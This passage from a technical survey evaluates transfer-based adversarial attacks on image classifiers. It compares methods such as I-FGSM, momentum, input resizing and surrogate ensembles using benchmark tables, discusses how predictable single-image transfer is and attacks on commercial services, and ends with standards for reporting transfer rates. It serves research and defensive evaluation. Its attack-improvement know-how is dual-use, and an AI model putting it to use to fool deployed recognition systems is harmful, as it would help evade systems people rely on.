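This is good evidence that perturbation size matters, but it does not show that direction is irrelevant. Ordinary I-FGSM runs do not reach a root-mean-square change of 15, which is close to the maximum. The update that Chen and colleagues describe also adds the gradient itself rather than its sign, so their attacks are similar to I-FGSM but not identical. Size alone does not easily explain the results for FGSM either. No attack with the same budget can make a noticeably larger perturbation than FGSM, yet the momentum attack fooled nearly twice as many images in Dong and colleagues' comparison.

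*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured both the transfer and the visibility of the same attacks, using 5,000 photographs and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column of the table converts the paper's signal-to-noise ratios into an approximate root-mean-square change. "Look-ahead" means that the attacker computes the gradient at the point the image would reach if it moved along the previous gradient.

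| Attack | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 79.6% | 72.7% | 10.0 |
| Momentum | 55.8% | 85.7% | 78.1% | 14.6 |
| Momentum with look-ahead | 66.0% | 92.1% | 87.7% | 12.8 |
| Resizing and padding | 69.8% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 10.2 |

Momentum gains 5 to 12 points over PGD with a perturbation almost half as large again. Resizing gains 19 to 26 points with hardly any increase in size, so most of its gain must come from direction. Look-ahead points the same way, since it beats plain momentum with a smaller perturbation. (The comparison is not perfectly clean: the momentum attacks ran for 10 steps, while the resizing attack ran for 50 and used five random copies of the image in each.)

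Momentum's lead over PGD is also much smaller here than its lead over I-FGSM was in 2017, probably largely because the baselines differ. Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks for enough steps to converge, whereas the ten steps of 1.6 used in 2017 leave much of the budget unused. Part of momentum's gain in 2017 came from compensating for a step size that was too small for the number of steps.

### Averaging gradients over nearby points

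A gradient describes the loss at a single point. A few pixel values away, the surrogate's gradient may look quite different, and a direction that works only at one exact image is unlikely to work on another network. An attacker can average this detail away by computing gradients at N random points around the current image:

ḡ = (1/N) × [∇ₓJ(xₜ + r₁, y) + … + ∇ₓJ(xₜ + r_N, y)]

Each r is noise drawn uniformly from a small range for every pixel value. The average then replaces the single gradient, usually inside the momentum update. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, treat this averaging as the common core of several recent attacks.

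Variance tuning, a widely used change to the method, adds a correction to the gradient at the current image. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* defines the correction as the average gradient nearby minus the gradient at the image. With this definition, adding the correction cancels the gradient at the image and leaves the nearby average, so variance tuning is the same as neighbourhood averaging.

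Each step takes N gradients, or N + 1 if the attacker also computes the gradient at the image. With N = 20, a ten-step attack takes 200 or 210 gradients, while I-FGSM takes 10.

### Searching for flat regions of the loss

Some attacks search for an image whose loss is high and stays high for nearby images. Suppose that the surrogate's loss, along some direction of change η, has two peaks. Near η = 4 it is 5 − 2(η − 4)², a sharp peak of height 5. Near η = −6 it is 4 − 0.1(η + 6)², a lower but much flatter peak. The target's loss has the same shape, shifted right by 1. An image at the surrogate's sharp peak then has a loss of 5 on the surrogate but only 3 on the target. An image at the flat peak has a loss of 4 on the surrogate and 3.9 on the target, so it works better against the target.

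RAP (reverse adversarial perturbation), the addition that nearly tripled Admix's targeted success at 300 steps, builds this into the objective. It seeks the image x′ within the budget that solves

max over x′ of [ min over n of J(x′ + n, y) ]

where n is a second small perturbation with its own limit. In each step, the attacker first runs a short attack in reverse, changing the image so that the loss falls as far as possible. The attacker computes the gradient at that worst point and uses it to update the image. With K reverse steps, each update costs K + 1 gradients.

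PGN (penalizing gradient norm) subtracts a penalty on the size of the gradient from the loss that the attack maximizes, which favors images where the loss is flat. The exact update would need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network. PGN estimates them from the difference between gradients at two nearby points, so it needs about two gradients for every point it samples.

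Flatness in pixels is at best an indirect sign that an image will fool other models. Niu and colleagues describe a flat maximum as one where small changes to the model's parameters barely alter the loss, whereas RAP and PGN test small changes to the pixels. My example treated a change of model as a sideways shift in the image, but real networks may differ in more complicated ways.

Niu and colleagues argue from plots of the loss that PGN finds flatter regions but lower peaks, because random sampling gives unsteady directions. They propose drawing each new point at a random distance from the previous one, in the direction of the gradient's sign, so that the samples move toward higher loss.

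### Several surrogates at once

If one surrogate is too little training data, the obvious remedy is more surrogates. Liu and colleagues combined k networks by averaging the probabilities they give to a class. For a targeted attack on class y*, the attacker minimises

J = −log[ w₁ · p₁(y* | x) + … + w_k · p_k(y* | x) ]

where the weights w add up to 1. The untargeted version pushes down the average probability of the true class.

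An image can achieve a low loss on the averaged probabilities without fooling every surrogate network. If three of four equally weighted networks give the chosen class a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.1, the average is 0.7 and the loss is only 0.36. In the targeted experiments, the individual surrogates predicted the chosen label on 63% to 99% of images.

One study held out each of five networks in turn and attacked the other four together, using 100 iterations of the Adam optimiser instead of sign steps. The table compares this with attacks on a single surrogate, giving the range across the four possible surrogates.

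| Held-out target | Chosen label, one surrogate | Chosen label, four surrogates | Any wrong label, one surrogate | Any wrong label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 61–81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 62–87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 66–83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 79–81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 82–95% | 95% |

The individual percentages are rough because the test used 100 photographs, but the increase in targeted transfer is far too large to be chance. The targeted images made with four surrogates had larger perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 compared with 23 for one surrogate. The larger size probably doesn't explain the increase, because Liu and colleagues also enlarged the single-surrogate perturbations and the chosen labels still did not transfer. In untargeted attacks, the images made with four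 surrogates transferred better even though their perturbations were smaller, at about 17 compared with 23. This is hard to explain except by a better perturbation direction, and it is some of the strongest support for the overfitting account.

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, which makes the success of averaging look odd. A little arithmetic removes the puzzle. Suppose that the surrogates' gradients have equal length, and that any two networks, the target included, have gradients with a cosine of 0.05. One surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's. The sum of four has a cosine of

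4 × 0.05 / √(4 + 12 × 0.05) ≈ 0.093

Adding gradients from several networks makes the small part they share grow faster than the parts specific to each network, because the specific parts point in unrelated directions. The same reasoning applies to averaging gradients over nearby points, as long as the parts specific to a network vary from point to point.

Dong and colleagues compared averaging the surrogate networks' probabilities, their losses, and their logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities). Averaging logits had the highest success rate in every comparison on held-out targets. When the attack used momentum and Inception v3 was the held-out target, the success rate was 87.9% for logits, 83.3% for probabilities and 81.9% for losses. Each step requires one gradient per surrogate, and the attacker has to find or train the extra networks.

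### Scores in 2026

The 2026 benchmark includes attacks of all these kinds. The plain ensemble uses four convolutional networks as surrogates, and the other attacks use only ResNet-50. For a fair comparison, the last column averages over the four transformers and the five defences, the nine models that no attack used as a surrogate. All figures are raw rates. In the cost column, N is the number of sampled points and K is the number of reverse steps.

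| Attack | Gradients per step | ViT | Adversarially trained model | Average on nine unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 (one step only) | 11.9% | 40.0% | 23.2% |
| I-FGSM | 1 | 7.5% | 39.7% | 19.1% |
| Momentum | 1 | 14.5% | 40.6% | 27.7% |
| Resizing, with momentum | 1 | 27.5% | 41.4% | 39.2% |
| Variance tuning, with momentum | N + 1 | 31.9% | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| RAP | K + 1 | 23.8% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
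| PGN | about 2N | 50.1% | 49.0% | 62.0% |
| MEF | many | 68.4% | 47.6% | 69.7% |
| Four surrogates, with momentum | 4 | 32.2% | 43.4% | 52.2% |
| OPS | many | 90.6% | 60.9% | 87.7% |

MEF, a later method that searches for flat regions, has the highest score among the benchmark's gradient-based attacks. OPS combines random transformations of the image with random noise and has the highest untargeted score of any attack in the benchmark.

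With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same perturbation budget, OPS images fool ViT 90.6% of the time, compared with 7.5% for plain I-FGSM. ResNet-50's gradients evidently contain directions that work on a transformer despite the difference in architecture, but I-FGSM doesn't find them. Perturbation size can't explain the gap, because FGSM uses nearly the whole budget and reaches only 11.9%.

These changes raise the error rate of the adversarially trained model much less. Momentum, resizing, variance tuning and even the use of four surrogate models add less than 4 points to its error rate under I-FGSM. Only OPS adds more than 20 points.

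The benchmark also allows a rough check on flatness. GNP, which penalises steepness but does not sample a neighbourhood, averages 32.0% on the nine models, about 4 points above momentum. GRA, which averages gradients over nearby points and damps changes that keep reversing, averages 59.5%. PGN, which both samples nearby points and penalises steepness, averages 62.0%. These figures suggest that most of PGN's gain comes from the sampling, but the methods differ in other details, and averaging may itself lead the attack towards flatter regions.

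For targeted attacks, the plain ensemble does far worse than Liu and colleagues' results suggest. In the benchmark, it produced the chosen label for 40.4% to 99.7% of images on the four convolutional networks, which were presumably its surrogates, but for no more than 0.9% on any other model. Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and did not apply the limit of 16. L2T, which uses a single surrogate and learned combinations of image transformations, did much better on the transformers, at 41.5% to 93.6%.

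### Comparisons at equal cost

The attacks behind these scores use different amounts of computation. In ten steps, I-FGSM and its momentum version each compute 10 gradients, an attack on four surrogates computes 40, and RAP with ten reverse steps computes 110. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* recommends that researchers report the amount of computation, and criticizes several later attacks for not beating older ones. In its table of gradient-based attacks, 10 of the 21 methods listed after variance tuning have a lower average than variance tuning.

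That count is a little unfair, because variance tuning itself takes a lot of computation and some of the ten appear to need only one gradient per step. Plain momentum is a fairer baseline for those. Two attacks highlighted in the benchmark, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, adapt the step size and the momentum during the attack. They average 26.3% and 28.5% on the nine unseen models, about the same as the 27.7% for momentum, which dates from 2017.

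Zhao and colleagues compared five attacks that alter the image before computing the gradient, giving each the same number of random copies per step. The original papers had mostly skipped this comparison. The five methods were resizing, translation, scaling of the pixel values, added noise (their interpretation of variance tuning) and Admix, which mixes in a picture from another class. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, resizing transferred best at 1, 5 and 20 copies, although it was the oldest method. More copies improved transfer for all five.

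The top methods ranked in the same order with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and five copies. On Inception v3, resizing reached 69.8%, added noise 67.1%, translation 63.0%, scaling 61.8% and Admix 53.4%.

In the 2026 benchmark, by contrast, Admix beats resizing by 45.7% to 39.2% on the nine unseen models. The number of copies is a likely reason. DEM, an early extension of resizing that averages over several differently resized copies, beats Admix with 56.9%. OPS scores 31 points higher than DEM, but the benchmark does not show how much of that lead would remain if DEM used as many gradients as OPS.

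## What a measured rate says about an unknown system

The results of a transfer experiment form a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each target model. A cell contains 1 if the altered photograph fooled the model and 0 if it did not. A transfer rate is the average of one or more columns. Anyone who applies the rate to a new system is guessing the average of an unmeasured column, or the value of a single cell if they apply it to one image.

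Testing more photographs makes the measured rates more precise but does little to help predict the rate for a new model. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fooled the seven ordinarily trained targets at rates from 7.5% to 36.5%, with a mean of 19.6% and a standard deviation of 11 points. If an eighth model came from the same population as those seven, a rough 95% prediction interval for its rate would run from zero to nearly 50%. The 1,000 photographs already fix each of the seven rates to within about 3 points, so testing 50,000 would hardly narrow the interval. The interval also assumes that the seven are a random sample of the systems an attacker might face, whereas researchers choose well-known networks with public weights.

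### Predicting a single image

Katzir and Elovici asked whether an attacker can know in advance that a particular image will transfer. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, they assumed the attacker knew everything about the target except its weights. They attacked one surrogate and tested the images on 100 targets with the same architecture, training data and training procedure. The models differed only in their random initial weights.

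The attack was a white-box version of HopSkipJump, not I-FGSM. It moves along the border between two classes and can find many altered versions of the same image. The table gives the results for handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Altered versions of each | 100 | 100 |
| Mean share of targets fooled | 8% | 36% |
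| Mean share giving the surrogate's wrong label | 2% | 23% |
| Standard deviation among versions of one image | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation among all versions | 0.18 | 0.45 |

On MNIST, the 100 versions of a digit did about equally well, while different digits did very differently. Success therefore depended much more on the digit the attacker started from than on the particular perturbation. Very few digits yielded images that fooled 80% or more of the targets. (The last figure for CIFAR-10 is puzzling. With a mean of 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.45 is close to the largest possible, and would mean that most images fooled either nearly all the targets or nearly none. Katzir and Elovici report that perfect transfer was extremely rare.)

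They then trained a second surrogate on CIFAR-10, again changing only the random starting weights, and ran matching attacks on both. The two surrogates' images had the same outcome, success or failure, in 80% of the results. When success also required the target to repeat the surrogate's wrong label, the agreement was 82%.

Most of this agreement is shared failure. When the images that fooled no target are excluded, agreement falls to 27% for any change of label and 14% for the same wrong label. The disagreements are 20% of all cases and 73% of the cases left after the exclusion, so the cases left are about 27% of the total. Both images succeeded in at most 27% of those, or about 7% of all cases. Adding half of the disagreements gives an average success rate of at most 17%. Two unrelated attacks with that success rate would agree just over 70% of the time, because both would usually fail,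 so the 80% is weak evidence that the two surrogates' results are related. When one surrogate's image fooled a given target, the other surrogate's image also fooled that target at most about 43% of the time.

An attacker with a single attempt therefore cannot treat one success in the laboratory as a guarantee. Katzir and Elovici give the example of someone trying to evade an airport's face recognition system, for whom even a 20% chance of detection is too high. They conclude that transfer poses little threat from attackers who cannot risk failure. That is reasonable for those attackers, but it does not apply to one who loses nothing by failing and can try again.

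The benefit of repeated attempts depends on whether they succeed independently of each other. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. If one photograph in five always worked and the others never did, trying ten versions of the same photograph would succeed only 20% of the time. The MNIST results are closer to the second case, so an attacker would gain more from trying a different photograph than from trying a different perturbation.

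Katzir and Elovici also say that predicting whether a given image will transfer is practically impossible, a stronger claim than their results support. HopSkipJump leaves its images very close to the surrogate's class border, so a small difference between two models can change the outcome. I-FGSM usually pushes an image well past the border, so its outcomes may depend less on the random weights. An attacker could also train many models, test images on them, and send only an image that fooled them all. This would help less if the target were a different kind of model. When Katzir and Elovici tested the MNIST images on 100 random forests, the images fooled an average of 74% of the forests, compared with 8% of the networks, and the correlation between an image's success on the networks and on the forests was only 0.24.

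### Easily fooled photographs

Some of the difference between photographs is visible before any attack. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues used the 19,025 ImageNet validation photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, about 38% of the set. They attacked every photograph on each network and tested the results on the other six, with a budget of 38, more than twice the usual 16.

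*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* also reports a test in which the photographs were altered without gradients, by adding random noise or changing the contrast within the same budget. This changed the label on at least one network for 9,615 photographs, about half of the total. The paper calls these photographs fragile and the others hard. Its supplement gives separate transfer rates for the two groups, and the table shows the rates for PGD images made on ResNet-50.

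| Target | All photographs | Fragile | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 42.7% | 70.9% | 17.3% |
| VGG-16 | 31.5% | 50.9% | 14.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 27.8% | 44.2% | 14.2% |
| AlexNet | 23.3% | 42.5% | 5.9% |
| ViT-B | 3.6% | 6.7% | 0.4% |

(For some targets, the counts behind the two groups add up to slightly more than the count for all photographs.)

Adversarial images made from fragile photographs transferred three to seven times as often as those made from hard ones on the convolutional networks, and about 17 times as often on the transformer. Adding momentum strengthened the attack and narrowed the gap on easy target models such as VGG-16, where the rates were 95.1% for fragile photographs and 82.0% for hard ones. On ViT-B, the rates were still 36.6% and 13.7%.

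These rates somewhat overstate how often a transfer attacker would succeed, because Ozbulak and colleagues checked the target models after every step and kept the smallest change that worked, which a transfer attacker could not do.

A simpler sign of fragility is the ratio of a network's second-highest class probability to its highest on the clean photograph. A ratio near 1 means that two classes are almost tied. For PGD images made on ViT-L, a larger vision transformer, and tested on AlexNet, the average transfer rate was 34.2% over all photographs, 88.2% for the tenth with the highest ratios, and 1.7% for the tenth with the lowest. This is the best evidence that whether a single image transfers is partly predictable, although the correlation between the ratio and the number of successful transfers was a moderate 0.58 for PGD.

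An attacker who can use any photograph should have a much higher success rate than one who has to alter a particular, clearly recognisable picture. A published average may not match either attacker's rate. Researchers usually keep only photographs that every tested model classifies correctly. This probably also removes many ambiguous photographs, which would make the remaining set harder to attack.

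Ozbulak and colleagues are best known for a different number. They drew 1,000 photographs at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that the transfer rate could differ by up to 12.5 points between the lowest and the highest sample. This sounds alarming, but it compares the most extreme results of 10,000 draws. For the ViT-L images tested on AlexNet, the PGD rates ranged from 28.1% to 40.4%, and ordinary sampling error would produce a range of about 11 points over that many draws. Most single samples should fall within 3 points of the average. (The range for the C&W attack, 6.1% to 18.2%, is wider than simple random sampling would normally give.)

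Removing the photographs with the highest and lowest probability ratios reduced the largest difference from 12.5 points to 7.6. But random selection is a much smaller problem than selection by a rule that favours ambiguous or clear pictures, and readers can detect such a rule only if researchers publish the list of photographs.

### Success at one distance and at many

Most of the rates so far come from attacks with a fixed budget, usually 16. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) argues that fixing the budget hides how well the surrogate's direction suits the target. If an attack needs a very large change to fool a robust surrogate, the resulting image will probably also fool a weak target. The surrogate will then look like a good choice, even though an attack on a different one might have fooled the same target with a much smaller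 change.

Some researchers measure how far an image has to move before the target model mislabels it. They attack a surrogate model to find a direction, then move the image in a straight line along it until the target's label changes. They measure distance as the root-mean-square change in pixel values. Plotting the share of images that fool the target against distance shows the success rate at every distance.

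They compare this curve with two others for the same target, one from white-box attacks and one from query attacks that see only the target's labels and may ask 2,000 times. Writing D for the mean distance that each kind of attack needs, their score is

score = (D_query − D_transfer) / (D_query − D_white-box)

A score of 1 means the transferred directions are as good as a white-box attack, and 0 means they are as good as the query attack. The score is negative if they are worse than the query attack. If the mean distances were 10 for the query attack, 0.5 for the white-box attack and 6 for the transfer attack, the score would be 4/9.5, or 0.42. If the transfer attack had a mean distance of 14 instead, the score would be −0.42.

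Maho and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet models on 100 photographs that all the models classified correctly. They did not use a model as a surrogate for a target from the same architecture family. The next table gives average scores. "Selected" means that the attacker first sends the target 200 ordinary photographs to find similar models, then also considers how well each image works on the attacker's own models.

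| Attack | Best surrogate | Selected surrogate | Random surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.29 | −0.03 | not given |
| PGD | 0.29 | −0.01 | not given |
| Resizing and padding | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Resizing and padding, three surrogates | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

With I-FGSM, even a carefully selected surrogate gave directions no better on average than the query attack's. The best surrogate raised the score to 0.29, but an attacker would need to know the outcome in advance to choose it. For one photograph attacked on the network ConViT-base, the distance was 5.6 with the best surrogate, 35.9 with a random one and 87.8 with the worst.

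The score uses mean distances, so one large distance can distort it. Suppose a query attack needs a distance of 10 on each of ten photographs, and a transfer attack needs 5 on nine of them and 100 on the tenth. The transfer attack does better on nine photographs, but its mean is 14.5 and its score is negative. The curve would show both facts. A transfer attack with a negative score can still be useful, since the attacker may have no way to send 2,000 queries. Finding the exact distance also takes a few queries, so the method measures the quality of a direction more than the success of an attacker who gets no answers.

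The argument for curves is stronger than the argument for the score. Maho and colleagues found that ordinary white-box attacks gave better directions than resizing for images that needed only small changes, but resizing did much better for images that needed large ones. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with distance, so a comparison at one budget may not hold at another. A system's owner may care most about one budget, such as the largest change that reviewers would miss. Reporting rates at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 would serve this owner and also reveal most changes in ranking.

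### What laboratory tests give the attacker

In laboratory tests of transfer attacks, the attacker usually lacks the target's weights but has a surrogate trained on the same photographs to recognise the same 1,000 classes. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, list 18 techniques and find that the surrogate and target had overlapping labels in the tests of all 18 and overlapping training data in nearly all. The tests of I-FGSM and its variants with momentum and resizing had both kinds of overlap. Under the paper's stricter definition of a black-box setting, the attacker knows only that the target can recognise the object in the picture.

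To measure how much this knowledge helps, they collected about 2 million photographs from Flickr and Google and trained their own surrogates on small subsets with 2, 14 or 25 classes and about 1,000 photographs per class. For comparison, they also used ImageNet networks as surrogates. The targets were three ordinary ImageNet networks. They trained a network to generate the perturbations instead of using I-FGSM. The table shows the average fall in the targets' accuracy.

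| Surrogates | 14 classes, own data | 25 classes, own data | 1,000 classes, ImageNet data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| MobileNet-v3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet-v3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

Surrogates with shared data and classes lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points more than the 25-class surrogates did. With only two classes, the first group of surrogates lowered accuracy by 33.6%, 24 points less than with ImageNet data. Laboratory tests therefore probably overstate the danger to an unknown system, but in this experiment most of the effect remained without the shared training set.

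However, the comparison changes several things at once. The ImageNet surrogates learned from far more photographs and many more classes, so they may simply have been better networks. The number of classes did not have a consistent effect, since the third group did slightly better with 14 than with 25. The attacker also knew more than the strict definition suggests, because the tests used six classes that the surrogates had learned. The result is a rough estimate of the advantage, and it may not apply to I-FGSM.

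### Tests on commercial systems

Most of these assumptions fail at once for a commercial service, and success is also harder to define. In 2016, Liu and colleagues submitted 400 adversarial images to Clarifai, a company that labels pictures. They didn't know its model or training data, and its labels were not the ImageNet classes. Half of the images came from untargeted attacks and half from targeted ones. In each half, 100 were made with VGG-16 as the surrogate and 100 with four networks together.

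Clarifai returned several labels for each picture, and Liu and colleagues judged for themselves whether these fitted. By that standard, it had labelled all 100 original photographs correctly. They report only that most of the untargeted images transferred. For the targeted images they give numbers:

| Surrogate | Labels unrelated to the true class | Labels close to the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
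| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

A "close" label did not have to match the target exactly. The commercial system labelled a viaduct "window" and "wall" after it was altered so that the surrogates would classify it as a window screen. It labelled a pug altered towards "sea lion" as "sea seal" and "ocean". In the laboratory, the same four-network images had produced the exact target class 38% of the time against ResNet-152. The fall to 18% suggests that targeted transfer was harder against the commercial system, but the 18% includes close labels, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 18% also has an interval of about ±8 points, because it comes from 100 images, and the perturbations were larger than a budget of 16 allows.

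In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao and colleagues evaluate four leading commercial platforms on object classification and gender classification, using 180 combinations of attack components. They identify two obstacles to measuring transfer on such services. A service may return several labels for one image, and its labels may not match those of the test collection. Suppose a service labels a clean photograph "pug, pet, grass" and the altered one "cat, pet, grass". The attack succeeds if only the first label counts, but fails if one correct label is enough.

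Mao and colleagues found that transfer attacks performed poorly on average when measured with metrics adapted to these problems, but that an attacker could get stable success rates by choosing the components well, for instance by using FGSM for object classification. The average over 180 settings is what an attacker would expect from choosing among them at random, so it understates what a better-informed attacker could do. Only some conclusions from laboratory studies held on the commercial platforms.

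Newer commercial systems that accept pictures and text are not necessarily safer. In the 2026 test of six closed multimodal models, a specialised targeted attack reached a mean success rate of 85.5% at 300 steps. This rate is not directly comparable with Clarifai's 18%, because the attack was different and ten years newer, and because a multimodal model can answer in sentences, so its rate depends on the rule for deciding when a description matches the chosen picture. With 100 image pairs per model, a single model's rate would have an interval of about ±7 points. The result shows that commercial secrecy is not always enough to stop transfer, but it does not show how often plain I-FGSM would succeed on those systems.

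### Estimating the risk in advance

To estimate a new system's risk from transferred attacks before anyone attacks it, Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing it with adversarial images from a deliberately varied set of surrogates. They select the surrogates by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. CKA finds which inputs produce similar internal activations in each network and compares the two patterns.

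Cox and Bunzel suggest treating surrogates that score above about 0.55 as similar to the target and those below about 0.35 as dissimilar, because most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. The owner should use at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. A regression would then estimate risk from the measured transfer rates.

The owner has the model and so can compute CKA, and testing several kinds of surrogate is better than testing one. But the proposal includes no experiment that checks an estimate against later attacks, and it does not specify the regression. Five surrogates would give the regression only five points, very few for predicting the rate of a sixth. The suggested thresholds are also close to the ends of the usual range, so the owner might struggle to find suitable networks.

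Transfer also depends on more than similarity. Maho and colleagues point out that similarity is the same in both directions, while transfer from one model to another can be much better than transfer back. When they chose surrogates by similarity alone, using a measure other than CKA, the resizing attack scored 0.18. It scored 0.40 when they also used information about how well each image worked on other models.

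The choice of attack may matter even more than the choice of surrogate. On ViT, the strongest attack in the 2026 benchmark succeeded about twelve times as often as I-FGSM with the same surrogate. An owner who varied the surrogates but tested only I-FGSM would have greatly underestimated the risk. Averaging over similar and dissimilar surrogates can also understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one surrogate that works.

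Cox and Bunzel are probably right that nobody can test every possible attack. (One result they cite in support is about a different problem, the difficulty of training a classifier on data with outliers.) A limited test can still show that a system is vulnerable, but not that it is safe from surrogates and attacks the owner left out. A transfer rate also leaves out how many people will try an attack, how often, and what they lose when an attempt fails, all of which a true probability of harm would have to include.

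### What a report of a transfer rate has to state

To interpret a measured rate, a reader first needs to know which images count in the denominator, what counts as success, and how often the target gets the clean versions wrong. For a service that returns several labels or free text, the report should state the exact matching rule and who applied it. If people judged the answers, it helps to have more than one judge, and for none of them to know which attack produced which image.

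A report of a transfer rate should describe the attack in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For I-FGSM, that means giving the perturbation budget, step size, number of steps, starting point, loss, file format and the surrogate's exact weights. Naming the architecture is not enough, because two ResNet-50s trained differently can have transfer rates that differ severalfold. A comparison between attacks should also give the actual size of the perturbations and the number of gradients each attack used, preferably at more than one budget.

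The report should list the photographs and say how the researchers chose them. If they kept only those that several models classified correctly, it should name the models and give the share of the collection that remained. It should also state each target's architecture, training data and any defence, and whether the surrogate shared that target's data or classes. Results for each target are more useful than one average, particularly if that average includes the surrogate. For a commercial service, the date of the test also matters because the provider may replace the model without notice.

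If the attacker made any choice after seeing the target's answers, such as when to stop or which surrogate to use, the report has to include that choice.

Researchers could settle many of these questions by publishing both models' labels for every photograph before and after the attack. Readers could then calculate the raw, conditional or target-filtered rate, remove photographs they consider too easy, and see whether two targets failed on the same images.
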